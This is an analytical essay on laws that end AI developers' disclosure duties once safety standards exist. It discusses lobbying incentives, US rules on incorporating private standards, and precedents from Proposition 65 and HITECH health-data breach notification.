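# Replacing disclosure duties with safety standards: effects on industry lobbying over AI rules

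## Disclosure duties, safety standards and the ways law connects them

Governments control dangerous products partly through disclosure duties and partly through safety standards. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish information about risks or incidents, or to report it to an authority. A safety standard is a document that states what a product, process or firm must do to be safe enough, and it is binding only if a law makes it so. Some laws connect the two with a replacement clause, which ends or suspends the disclosure duty once a standard exists, or for any firm that meets one. If reporting stops once a standard exists, firms may lobby for a weak standard as early as possible, since that would end the reporting while requiring little of them.

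The question matters in AI policy because disclosure came first there. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that because agreed safety standards could take "months to years" to develop, the largest AI developers should have to publish how they assess and reduce risk in the meantime. Anthropic, itself one of those developers, called this an interim step but did not propose that publication should stop when the standards arrived. One of its arguments for a law was that companies could then no longer withdraw disclosures they were making voluntarily. Still, calling the step "interim" leaves open what happens to the duty later, and whoever drafts the law has to decide.

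### What each kind of rule demands

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, imposes disclosure duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. US laws identify these companies by computing power and often by revenue or spending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, *California’s SB 53*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework each year that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The statute exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

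Neither duty sets a maximum level of risk for a model. Under these two duties alone, a developer could release a dangerous model as long as it described its precautions and reported what went wrong.

Disclosure mainly produces evidence. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes California's approach as starting with transparency to build an evidence base for later regulation, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for its proposal. The value of this evidence depends on how candid the reports are, and Brookings left open whether they would be informative or become boilerplate. The public loses little if a standard replaces boilerplate reports, but if it replaces informative ones, the public loses, among other things, a way to find out whether the standard works.

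A safety standard sets requirements for a firm to meet. US federal policy defines "standard" broadly, to include rules for products, production methods and management systems, as well as test methods and terminology. This definition comes from *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies on using private standards. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so a company's statement of principles would probably not count.

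A standard can prescribe a process or set a measurable limit, and the difference matters to anyone worried about weak standards. In a workshop where employees breathe solvent vapour, a limit would cap the concentration of solvent in the air, which an inspector could measure. A process standard might require the owner to appoint a responsible manager, assess the hazard every year and keep records. The owner could do all of this conscientiously while the air went on harming people. In AI, a process standard might require a developer to test each model for dangerous abilities and document the results, whereas a limit would name the test and the score at which the developer may not release the model.

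Federal policy draws a slightly different line, between performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open, and prescriptive standards, which may specify materials or how to build the product. Agencies should prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate", though the Office of Management and Budget concedes that many standards mix the two. This preference doesn't affect how strict the required result should be. It also doesn't exclude process standards, because the U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1995) counts "related management systems practices" as technical standards. Process standards may also be easier to write for AI. Anthropic argued against rigid government standards, saying that methods of evaluating models go out of date within months, and a numerical limit is useful only while the test used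 to measure it remains valid.

### How a private standard becomes US law

Private organisations write many safety standards. A standards body is any organisation that writes standards, such as the international body ISO, CEN-CENELEC in Europe or the US National Fire Protection Association. A consensus standard is one that a private body writes through committees seeking general agreement among interested parties.

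Under Circular A-119, a body must meet five conditions before its work counts as a consensus standard: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, which means general agreement but not unanimity. Balance requires that no single interest dominate the decisions. It is the main formal protection against regulatory capture, in which a rule-making body serves the firms it regulates more than the public. The protection has limits. A draft of the circular would have required meaningful opportunities to take part "at all stages", but the Office of Management and Budget dropped the phrase after many commenters objected to the burden, some arguing that the rules on transparency and due process already met the need. The office kept a warning that fees and the way committees work can shut out small firms, public interest groups and members of the public, and it listed such barriers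 among the factors agencies should weigh before using a standard.

A consensus standard is voluntary until a public authority adopts it. In the United States, authorities usually do this through incorporation by reference, which makes a private standard legally binding by naming it in a law or regulation without reprinting it. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The government may not hold anyone to a rule that an agency should have published there but did not, unless the person had actual notice of its terms. The Act treats outside material as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register has approved its incorporation.

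The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), cited as 1 CFR part 51, sets out the procedure. An agency first summarises the standard in the preamble to its proposed rule and discusses how interested people can obtain it. For the final rule, the agency sends the Director a written request at least 20 working days before submitting the rule for publication, and files a copy of the standard. The regulation must give the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and must make clear that following the standard is required.

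None of this tests the quality of the standard. In *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the rule that introduced the present requirements on summaries and availability, the Office of the Federal Register called itself a procedural agency without the expertise to second-guess other agencies' choices. It also declined to require free online access to incorporated standards, partly because that might force agencies to write their own. Some standards bodies offer free read-only copies and others charge. One commenter had argued that public access to incorporated text is "a critical safeguard to agency capture". That argument has some force where a standard replaces reporting, since people could lose free information and have to pay to read the standard.

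The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies rely on private standards. The 1995 Act goes further, providing that federal agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may depart from this where a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but its head must then send the Office of Management and Budget an explanation. The 1995 Act wrote into statute a policy that already existed in an earlier version of Circular A-119. The current version of the circular took effect in January 2016.

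In principle, the circular gives agencies broad discretion to reject a weak standard. They can reject one as "impractical" if it would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another, and they still decide how much risk is acceptable and how much protection the public gets. In practice, though, they face pressure to rely on private standards, particularly because of timing. Under the circular, an agency should not develop its own standard if a consensus body is already working on one that is likely to suit the agency and be ready in time. The agency should instead join the private committee, where its staff may vote on equal terms with other members, or at least follow the work. A private project that starts early can therefore keep an agency from starting its own standard.

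### Why a reference to a dated edition freezes the text

Incorporation covers only the edition that the Director approved. To adopt a later version, an agency has to publish a notice in the Federal Register and amend the Code of Federal Regulations. Suppose an agency incorporates the 2026 edition of a standard that caps a pollutant at 10 units, and in 2029 the committee lowers the cap to 5. The legal limit is still 10, so a firm that emits 9 still complies. If the committee had instead raised the cap to 20, the legal limit would also have stayed at 10. The rule prevents a private committee from changing federal law by revising its own document, but it also means that the law can fall behind the current standard.

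Circular A-119 calls on agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, or sooner if there is an urgent safety reason. An agency may decide not to adopt the latest edition, for instance because the added costs would outweigh the benefits, but it should explain why.

It is harder to establish how well this works. One commenter told the Office of the Federal Register that two-thirds of incorporated standards dated from 1995 or earlier. The office did not dispute the figure or offer its own count. An old standard is not necessarily weak (a sound method of measuring pipe thickness may last for decades), but the figure suggests that many references stay in place for a long time. The commenter wanted a sunset clause, under which each approval would lapse on a fixed date unless someone renewed it. The office declined because it had approved incorporations year by year from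 1979 to 1982 and found this neither practical nor efficient, and because it has no power to amend another agency's regulations. Where a replacement clause has ended a reporting duty, the new standard may therefore age for years with no automatic check and fewer reports to alert anyone.

A standard can also have legal effect without incorporation. A safe harbour protects firms from liability, or from a duty, if they meet a stated condition, which can be compliance with a private standard. The standard remains formally optional, but a commenter on the 2014 rule saw no real difference from incorporation, because the agency has to accept any firm inside the safe harbour as compliant and the safe harbour therefore becomes the normal way to comply. The Office of the Federal Register shared this concern but did not think its regulations covered it. The European Union uses a related device, the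 harmonised standard. A European standards body writes the standard at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the firm meets the legal duties the standard covers.

### Four links between duty and standard

A law that contains both a disclosure duty and a safety standard can connect them in one of four ways.

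- The duty ends for everyone when a standard exists. Even a firm that ignores the standard can stop reporting, unless some other rule makes the standard binding.
- The duty ends only for firms that meet the standard. This is a safe harbour from disclosure. SB 53 has a cautious version, under which California may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident reporting, but only if the federal reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter.
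- The duty continues beside the standard. Firms get no relief from reporting when the standard arrives, and their reports go on showing what happens under it.
- The duty begins only when the standard exists. A firm that dislikes the duty then gains from a late standard, or from none at all.

Disclosure duties can also end for reasons unrelated to a safety standard. A sunset clause may expire, or Congress may remove a state's duty through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, without setting a safety standard in its place. The cases that follow differ mainly in which of the four links they involve.

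## Why a firm might want a weak standard early

The argument that replacement clauses push firms toward weak, early standards depends on four claims:

- Disclosure costs firms enough to matter.
- Firms can influence what the standard requires.
- A standard written early will be weak.
- A weak standard will last.

The argument that a firm might want a weak standard early depends on four conditions. If disclosure costs firms little, they have little reason to replace it. If they cannot influence standards, their preferences don't affect the result. If early standards are usually strong, firms may prefer to keep reporting. If a weak standard is soon strengthened, the firm gains little from it and the public loses little.

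### How well the four claims hold up

Writing a report takes staff time, but the reactions of customers, courts and regulators can hurt a firm more. Wagner (2004), a legal scholar, argued that when the stakes are high, firms resist producing information that might incriminate them and pay to discredit public research suggesting that they cause harm.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, shows how much a disclosure duty can affect firms. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to significant amounts of any chemical that the state lists as known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. According to Stanford Law School, the law's author, David Roe, saw that once one brand removed a listed chemical, its competitors felt they had to do the same to avoid having the only product on the shelf with a cancer warning. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of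 a Conspicuous Law*, counted more than 5,000 enforcement suits and more than 22,000 formal notices of intent to sue. Those suits punish firms that fail to warn, so they reflect the burden of an uncertain duty more than the burden of the warning itself. The federal duty on factories to report toxic emissions, a later case, gives more direct evidence about the effect of publicity.

For AI developers, the harm from disclosure probably depends on the type of report. Under SB 53, the confidential incident reports should damage a developer's reputation less than the published risk frameworks.

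Firms can influence standards partly because they know their products better than officials do. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially vulnerable to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, regulators know less than firms, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Large technology firms often promote standards that match their internal practices. Rules on committee balance limit this, but steel conduit makers once won a vote on the US electrical code by recruiting new members to attend.

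It is less certain that an early standard would be weak. A committee can set a limit only on something it can measure, and few such measures exist for AI. Some commenters on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed to a lack of evaluation standards and of a broader science of measurement, though the report's working group disagreed with many of the criticisms it summarised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly found few substantive standards in existing rules, which generally require a company only to have some kind of safety and security policy. An AI standard written now would therefore probably describe a process or record what leading developers already do.

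Uncertainty can also justify a strict rule. A committee unsure how much of a chemical is dangerous could set the limit far below any dose known to cause harm. Early standards tend to be weak only when the people writing them resolve doubts in the firms' favour.

A weak standard may last because incorporation by reference freezes its text, but standards that a public agency writes itself can also be hard to change. Under California's Proposition 65, a business need not warn about lead if exposure is no more than 0.5 micrograms a day, a safe-harbour level that the state set in 1989. The California Chamber of Commerce's *State Proposals Would Increase Litigation, Number of Warnings Under Proposition 65* (2015) records that the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, asked the state to replace this level with a much lower one. The Chamber promised that it and a "vast coalition" of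 businesses would take part throughout the rulemaking.

Another group, the Mateel Environmental Justice Foundation, sued in 2015 to have the lead level struck down. The state's Court of Appeal upheld it, according to CalChamber's *California Court of Appeal Upholds Lead Safe Harbor Under Proposition 65*. Firms have reason to defend an established number because, as CalChamber explains, without this one they would have had to warn about any trace of lead or spend hundreds of thousands of dollars justifying their own. This does not prove that 0.5 micrograms is too high, but it suggests that a level that was too high would be hard to remove once firms depended on it.

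### A worked example

Some invented figures show how these claims fit together. Suppose that, over the next ten years, reporting would cost a firm 4 a year, a weak standard 1 a year, and a strong one 9. If a weak standard replaces reporting at the end of year 1, the firm pays 4 for the first year and 1 for each of the other nine, or 13 in total. The table gives the ten-year cost in each case.

| Standard | Reporting ends when the standard arrives | Reporting continues beside the standard |
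|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Weak, end of year 1 | 13 | 49 |
| Weak, end of year 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Strong, end of year 1 | 85 | 121 |
| Strong, end of year 5 | 65 | 85 |

If a safety standard replaces disclosure duties, the firm does best with a weak standard as soon as possible. If it can't have a weak standard, it prefers none, and if it must accept a strong one, it prefers to delay it. If the disclosure duties stay in place, any standard adds to the firm's costs, so it prefers none.

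Suppose reporting costs *r* a year over a period of *T* years, and a standard costing *s* a year arrives after *t* years. If the standard replaces reporting, the total cost is *rt* + *s*(*T* − *t*), which equals *sT* + (*r* − *s*)*t*, so each year of delay adds *r* − *s*. The firm therefore wants the standard early if it costs less than reporting, and saves money from delay if it costs more. In the example, each year's wait for a weak standard costs the firm 3, and each year's wait for a strong one saves it 5. If reporting continues alongside the standard, the total is *rT* + *s*(*T* − *t*), so each year of delay saves *s*, and a firm that cares only about cost never wants the standard sooner.

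Firms prefer weak standards to strong ones with or without a replacement clause. If a standard is certain to arrive at the end of year 1, a weak one saves the firm 72, whether reporting ends (85 less 13) or continues (121 less 49). The clause affects whether the firm wants a weak standard at all. Without the clause, a weak standard at the end of year 1 would cost the firm 9 more than no standard, so the firm would probably oppose one. With the clause, a weak standard would save the firm 27 compared with no standard, and the firm could profitably spend anything less than 27 on lobbying for one.

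The firm also risks the committee writing a strong standard instead. In this example, it expects to gain on average from an early standard only if it puts the chance of a strong one below three in eight. A firm with little influence over the committee might reasonably prefer to keep reporting.

How long the weak standard lasts matters for the same reason. Suppose it arrives at the end of year 1 and a strong standard later replaces it. The weak standard would have to last at least six of the remaining nine years for the firm to pay less than it would by continuing to report. If the committee could be relied on to tighten the standard after three years, the firm would pay 61 in total, compared with 40 if it had kept reporting.

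### How the terms of the clause change the incentive

Legislators can change these incentives through the terms of the replacement clause, for example by setting a minimum content for the standard. If the cheapest standard the law allows costs the firm 3 a year, an early standard brings the firm's total cost to 31, and the firm still wants one. If the cheapest costs 5 a year, the total rises to 49, and the firm would rather have no standard. A minimum rules out the weakest standards, but if complying costs firms more than reporting does, they have a reason to obstruct work on the standard.

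Proposition 65 has minimums of this kind. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency that sets the safe-harbour levels, explains in *Proposition 65 in Plain Language* that the level for a chemical that causes cancer must correspond to no more than one additional cancer per 100,000 people exposed for 70 years. For reproductive harm, the agency divides the highest exposure shown to do no harm by 1,000. Polsky and Schwarzman note that the divisor is in the statute, whereas the cancer threshold is in a regulation, which is usually easier to change. CalChamber (2014), writing for an industry coalition, asked for a default cancer threshold ten times looser for chemicals in food, and for an exemption for those that form naturally in cooking.

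A minimum for AI would be harder to write, since the law would have to describe an adequate standard before anyone had agreed on one. Without a minimum, a firm might obtain relief in return for very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a similar problem with the proposal to shield developers from liability if they submit to audits. A broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would give companies "something for nothing" and leave almost everyone else worse off.

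Another option is to have the standard expire. Suppose the weak standard arrives at the end of year 1, lapses three years later, and reporting resumes. The firm's total is then 31, compared with 13 for a permanent weak standard. The firm still wants the standard, but the most it would spend on lobbying falls from 27 to 9, and it will have to lobby again if it wants a renewal. This works only if reporting resumes. If nothing replaces the lapsed standard, the firm pays only 7 over the ten years.

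Some laws impose no duties until a standard exists. If reporting and the standard begin together, a weak standard costs the firm 45 if it arrives at the end of year 1, 25 at the end of year 5, and nothing if it never arrives. Delay therefore always lowers the firm's costs, however weak the standard. A firm in this position might ask for more consultation or a better standard simply to cause delay.

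A firm's preference also depends on whether it has to follow the standard. If it can ignore the standard and still stop reporting, it pays only the 4 for its first year, so it wants a standard published quickly and has no reason to care about the content. If the exemption covers only firms that meet a voluntary standard, the firm can choose the cheaper of reporting and compliance. A weak standard at the end of year 1 still lowers its total to 13, but a strong one does it no harm, because it can keep reporting for a total of 40. Such a firm can safely support early drafting even if it expects to lose the argument over content.

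### The case for replacement

Replacement clauses have a respectable defence, which also starts from the firm's wish to escape the duty. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, applied an idea from the contract scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner to environmental law. Contract law has default rules, which fill gaps when the parties have not agreed on a term. Ayres and Gertner noticed that some defaults are harsher than the parties would choose, and called these penalty defaults. To escape one, a party has to bargain for a different term, which reveals information it might otherwise have withheld.

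Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A miller sued a shipper for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court refused to award them because the shipper had not known how much depended on the delivery. After that, a customer with unusually large potential losses had good reason to tell the shipper in advance.

Karkkainen saw the same effect in some regulation. Normally an agency has to gather the evidence that justifies a rule, so a firm that says nothing about its risks may avoid regulation altogether. A harsh default gives the firm a reason to share what it knows, because the default applies until the firm helps produce an acceptable alternative. He considered Proposition 65 the leading example. The law requires a "clear and reasonable" warning without defining one, and a polluter may not know exactly whom it has exposed. Private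 citizens can sue, penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and the defendant has to prove that the exposure was too small to matter. A numerical safe-harbour level removes most of this uncertainty, so firms have reason to give the state their data and help it set one.

Businesses cooperated, and by the time Karkkainen wrote, California had set nearly 300 levels, far faster and more cheaply than conventional regulation had managed. It now has over 300, according to OEHHA's *Businesses and Proposition 65*. Firms still have the incentive where a level is missing. Bloomberg Government's *CA's Proposition 65 Safe-Harbor Level Adds Clarity for Businesses* reports that private enforcers served more than 1,400 violation notices over DEA, a chemical in cosmetics, more than 1,300 of them since January 2023. Without a state level for DEA, each firm has to show for itself that exposure poses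 no significant risk, and the calculation can be expensive.

Emissions also seem to have fallen. Roe credited Proposition 65 with an 85 percent drop in California's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50 percent nationally. But as Karkkainen acknowledges, federal emissions reporting and ordinary regulation were also in effect in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to this law.

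Karkkainen's other main example of success is the "land ban" on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress, frustrated by the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) slowness, set dates after which firms could no longer put certain categories of waste in the ground unless they had treated it to EPA standards. After a decade of inaction, the agency issued its standards on time for every category. Waste firms pressed the agency to finish the work rather than obstructing it, as might have been expected. This history can also support the opposite view, since the firms wanted what another scholar, Matthew Zinn, described as "more palatable rules" before the deadline. Karkkainen's evidence that the ban worked is mostly that the standards arrived on time and that firms cooperated, which doesn't show how protective the standards were.

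In the worked example, a penalty default has to cost more than the standard the public wants. Reporting costs 4 a year, which gives a firm no reason to accept a standard costing 9. If the default cost 12 a year, a strong standard at the end of year 1 would reduce the firm's total from 120 to 93, and the firm would have reason to help write it. But a weak standard would reduce the total to 21. A harsher default makes firms more willing to accept any standard, including a weak one, so the law still needs to set minimum requirements for the standard. Karkkainen similarly wrote that regulators should ideally approve an alternative only if its environmental results match or beat those of the default. I see no sign that the AI duties so far come close to being a penalty default in this sense, because publishing a framework once a year probably costs much less than meeting a strong safety standard.

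The US environmental impact statement is an example of what can go wrong when agencies avoid a disclosure duty. Federal agencies must publish one before any action that would significantly affect the environment. The process is slow and costly, so agencies often add protections that bring the expected effects below the threshold, and then publish a much shorter finding instead. Karkkainen thought this probably helps the environment, but the courts have not consistently required agencies to carry out the promised protections, and usually nobody monitors the results. He proposed measuring the effects after each project and adjusting the protections if they fell short. A law that replaced AI reporting with a standard could similarly still require the reports needed to check whether the standard works.

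### Forestalling regulation and burdening rivals

Firms sometimes adopt standards before any duty exists, to prevent one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which it costs consumers something to organise and enter politics. Suppose organising costs consumers 10 and strict regulation would be worth 15 to them, so they will campaign for it. If firms voluntarily adopt measures worth 6 to consumers, strict regulation would add only 9, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their toxic releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

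Experiments in the *American Political Science Review* support the political half of this account. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, researchers presented voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry joined. An industry that agrees on a standard may therefore weaken support for binding rules even if no law contains a replacement clause.

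A replacement clause can make it cheaper for firms to forestall stricter rules. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, firms have to do enough to make a political campaign unattractive, so the threat of a campaign sets a rough minimum. If a statute ends reporting as soon as any standard exists, firms need only a standard that satisfies the statute.

But some firms want strict rules. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Suppose a product standard adds 2 per unit to the dominant firm's average cost and 5 to the cost of the last unit its rivals produce. If customers buy the same amount at any price, the price rises by 5 and the dominant firm earns 3 more on each unit. If customers buy less as prices rise, the price rises by less than 5, and the firm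 may lose. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, extended the argument to lobbying and showed that the same regulation can be worth very different amounts to different firms. They cautioned that there was little decisive evidence that firms had obtained safety or environmental rules for this reason. A rule can also benefit consumers while raising some firms' profits.

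The worked example changes if a leading firm already does most of what the strong standard requires, so that complying costs it only 2 a year. With replacement, a strong standard at the end of year 1 brings its total cost to 22, while a competitor paying the full 9 a year faces 85. The leader would want the strong standard early even if it gained no customers. But a standard that burdens rivals is not necessarily safer. If it mirrors the leader's internal practices, as *Law Proofing the Future* describes, a smaller developer with a different type of system might spend heavily on compliance without reducing any risk.

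### Where the model falls short

The example's least realistic assumption is that firms are alike. Puller (2006) modelled firms that can use innovation to influence a later standard. In the model, a firm may hold back an invention so that the regulator does not tighten the rules, or develop it so that the regulator imposes a requirement that hurts competitors. The choice depends on the relative size of the two effects. Leaders and smaller firms could therefore ask for different standards when lobbying over a replacement clause.

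A firm may keep publishing after the duty ends to protect its reputation. Commenters on the California report noted that AI companies already publish safety reports and other documents voluntarily. If a firm went on spending 3 a year on publication, replacing the duty would save it only 1 a year, which is what the weak standard costs, so it would gain nothing from an early standard. But a firm might publish less once the law no longer required it, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting a legal duty.

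The costs of a standard can also depend on who else has to follow it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it. In the model, a weak safety minimum imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no rule, because the developer can spend less on safety and leave the specialist to reach the minimum. Appropriate minimums on both firms can raise safety and leave both better off, since each can rely on the other to do its part. The paper does not model lobbying or disclosure, but its results suggest that developers have a reason to favour weak rules for their customers, and that some firms could prefer a stronger standard that covers everyone.

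Finally, the example counts only what a standard costs the firm, which may have little to do with how much harm it prevents. In the solvent workshop, a rule that every drum must have a lid might cost almost nothing and remove most of the vapour. The owner would gladly adopt it in place of annual reports, and the workers would be better off too, at least if the reports had led to no other improvement. That is easier to check while someone is still measuring the air.

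## Health-data breaches: no notice needed if the data were encrypted

Since 2009, US hospitals and health insurers have had to tell patients when someone gains improper access to their medical records, unless the records were encrypted by a method the government specifies. Encryption is voluntary, so a hospital can choose whichever is cheaper, encrypting or notifying, just as the firm in the worked example can either meet a standard or keep reporting. This is the closest older precedent for excusing AI developers from reporting if they meet a safety standard.

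### What a hospital must report

The rule comes from section 13402 of the HITECH Act, which Congress passed in 2009 within its economic stimulus law. (The initials stand for Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health.) The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires a hospital to write to each affected patient within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell the news media. The hospital must report every breach to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), immediately if 500 or more people are affected and otherwise in a yearly log. On its website, HHS names the firms responsible for large breaches.

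The notice rules apply only to "unsecured" health information. Congress required secured information to be "unusable, unreadable, or indecipherable" to unauthorised people, but left HHS to specify which technologies achieve this. HHS had 60 days to issue this guidance and must update it every year.

Congress also provided a fallback in case HHS was late with its guidance. Information would then count as secure if the firm protected it with a technology standard that achieved the same result and was developed or endorsed by an accredited standards body. A delay would therefore have let private committees choose the standard instead of HHS. A hospital that expected the committees to be more lenient would have gained from this, although the required result limited how lenient they could be. HHS issued the guidance on time, on April 17, 2009, so the fallback never took effect.

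HHS's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), the rule that put section 13402 into effect that August, contains an updated version of the guidance, which accepts only two methods, encryption and destruction. For encryption it refers to publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that now also writes voluntary guidance on AI. Stored data must follow NIST's guide to storage encryption, and data moving across a network must meet similar requirements. The exemption does not apply if the thief also obtained the key, so HHS told firms to keep keys on a separate device from the data. To qualify, hospitals have to shred paper records, because blacking out names is not enough.

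NIST had already written these publications, and they were demanding. The Markle Foundation's health programme and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wanted strict notice rules. Their 2009 comment letter to HHS, *HITECH Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information Rulemaking*, described the listed methods as strong and current.

The exemption covers particular data rather than whole firms, so a firm cannot adopt the standard once and stop reporting altogether. A hospital that encrypts its laptops but not its billing server, for example, still has to report a theft from the server. Breaches of encrypted data do not reach the public list. If someone later broke one of the approved encryption methods, there would probably be no public record of whose files thieves already held.

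### What firms could still lobby over

HHS invited comments on the April guidance and answered them in the August rule. Many commenters wanted access controls, such as passwords and user permissions, to count as securing data. Most hospitals probably had these already, so they could have qualified for the exemption with almost no new spending. HHS refused because anyone who got past the controls could read everything. It also refused to count redaction of paper records, which it did not consider a standardised method.

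Most of the commenters who discussed "limited data sets", which are records without names, addresses and 14 other identifiers, wanted breaches of these exempted from notice too. Researchers often use such records. The commenters argued that a hospital would struggle to notify patients whose names it had removed, and that research would suffer if hospitals stopped sharing the records. HHS again refused, because someone could combine the remaining details with other databases to identify the patients. HHS did not identify the commenters, so some of them may have been researchers rather than firms trying to avoid the duty.

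Commenters had more success with the definition of a breach. The Act covers improper access that "compromises the security or privacy" of health information, and many commenters asked HHS to read this as requiring a risk of harm to the patient. They argued that people would otherwise receive many notices about trivial incidents, and that many state laws already had a harm threshold. HHS agreed, and its 2009 rule required a hospital to notify patients only if the breach posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. The hospital assessed that risk itself.

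HHS gave the example of a hospital that improperly reveals a patient's name and the fact that he received services there. This might not pose a significant risk, but revealing that he had cancer treatment probably would. Markle and CDT replied that a hospital cannot know the risk, because news of an ordinary visit could keep an executive from being promoted or endanger a victim of domestic abuse. They also quoted a hospital's security manager, who thought the rule left firms "strongly incentivized not to report".

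In its 2013 final rule, HHS replaced the harm threshold with what it called a "more objective standard" (Federal Register, 2013). A hospital now has to notify patients unless it can show a low probability that the breach compromised their information. *DataBreaches.net*'s post *At long last HHS unveils modifications to the HIPAA privacy security enforcement* (2013) quotes the department's explanation that some people had read the old test as setting a much higher threshold than HHS intended. The rule also removed a smaller concession from 2009, an automatic exemption for limited data sets that left out birth dates and zip codes. According to Inside Privacy's *HITECH Update 3 HHS Revises Breach Notification Rule*, HHS still expected hospitals to find little risk in most such cases. The looser duty therefore lasted a little over three years.

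Even the looser duty produced a lot of information. When HHS estimated the cost of the 2009 rule, the best source it could find was a volunteer-run database that listed 106 breaches of medical data for 2008. By 2013, HHS expected reports of about 19,000 breaches a year, although many of these were presumably small.

The states had less demanding exemptions. Most had passed breach-notice laws before 2009, covering firms of all kinds. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, report that the security software industry lobbied states aggressively for broad exemptions, which would encourage firms to buy its products. Of the 41 laws they tabulated, 26 exempted all encrypted data, even if the thief had the key, and 10 withdrew the exemption in that case. Critics complained that most exemptions were worded so generally that even a trivial, insecure algorithm could satisfy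 them.

The argument about replacement clauses is usually made only about the firms that have to report. Here the pressure for a weak exemption came at least partly from firms that sold compliance products, which would want an early standard even if reporting cost their customers very little.

### Whether the exemptions protected patients

Miller and Tucker also tested the effect of the state exemptions. They combined an annual survey of hospital technology with volunteers' records of publicised data breaches, covering 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. About 1.9 percent of the hospitals had a publicised breach in an average year.

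The exemptions persuaded hospitals to encrypt. In states whose laws exempted all encrypted data, the share of hospitals using encryption software rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after it. In states with a breach law but no such exemption, it rose from 50 to 54 percent. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Miller and Tucker estimated that an exemption raised the share by about 11 percentage points. They found no such effect in states whose breach laws did not apply to hospitals, which supports the idea that hospitals encrypted to avoid sending notices.

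Hospitals were probably doing this more to avoid lost business and lawsuits than to save on notification costs, which fits the earlier point that the reaction to a disclosure can hurt a firm more than the paperwork. HHS put the average cost of notification at about $160,000 per breach, including some $68,000 for the time patients would spend on the phone. A hospital with a 1.9 percent chance of a breach each year would therefore expect to pay roughly $1,800 a year itself.

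Hospitals with encryption software, however, were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicised breach, after adjusting for their size and other technology. This might only mean that hospitals with the most valuable data are more likely both to encrypt and to attract thieves. Miller and Tucker therefore used the state exemptions as a natural experiment, because an exemption gives a hospital a reason to encrypt but should not otherwise affect its chance of losing data. They estimated that encryption raised the yearly chance of a publicised breach by 1.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9). The increase came mainly from fraud by insiders and from lost equipment.

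An effect almost as large as the average breach rate is surprising, and the estimate assumes that the exemptions are connected with breaches only through encryption. The survey recorded whether a hospital used encryption, but not how widely. The breach records count a lost laptop whether or not anyone could read its files. The study therefore doesn't show that encryption harmed patients, and Miller and Tucker thought it very likely that encryption limits the harm when thieves take data.

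Encryption might not reduce losses, for several reasons. It doesn't stop anyone from stealing or mislaying a computer, and it doesn't protect the data if the password is lost with the computer. In 2006 a thief took a laptop holding details of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car in Detroit. The hospital had encrypted the data, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Encryption also does little to stop employees with legitimate access from selling records. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may become careless once they believe the data are safe, though they had no direct evidence of this.

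The exemption may make this worse because it rewards encryption but not staff training or better control of insiders. A hospital that must report every loss has a reason to take any precaution that works.

How much the public loses from an exemption depends on how much good the notices do. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) studied this using consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, by which time 45 states had breach-notice laws. It grouped the complaints by state and half-year, giving 800 observations, and compared changes in identity theft between states that had adopted a law and states that had not. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between states and of changes that affected the whole country.

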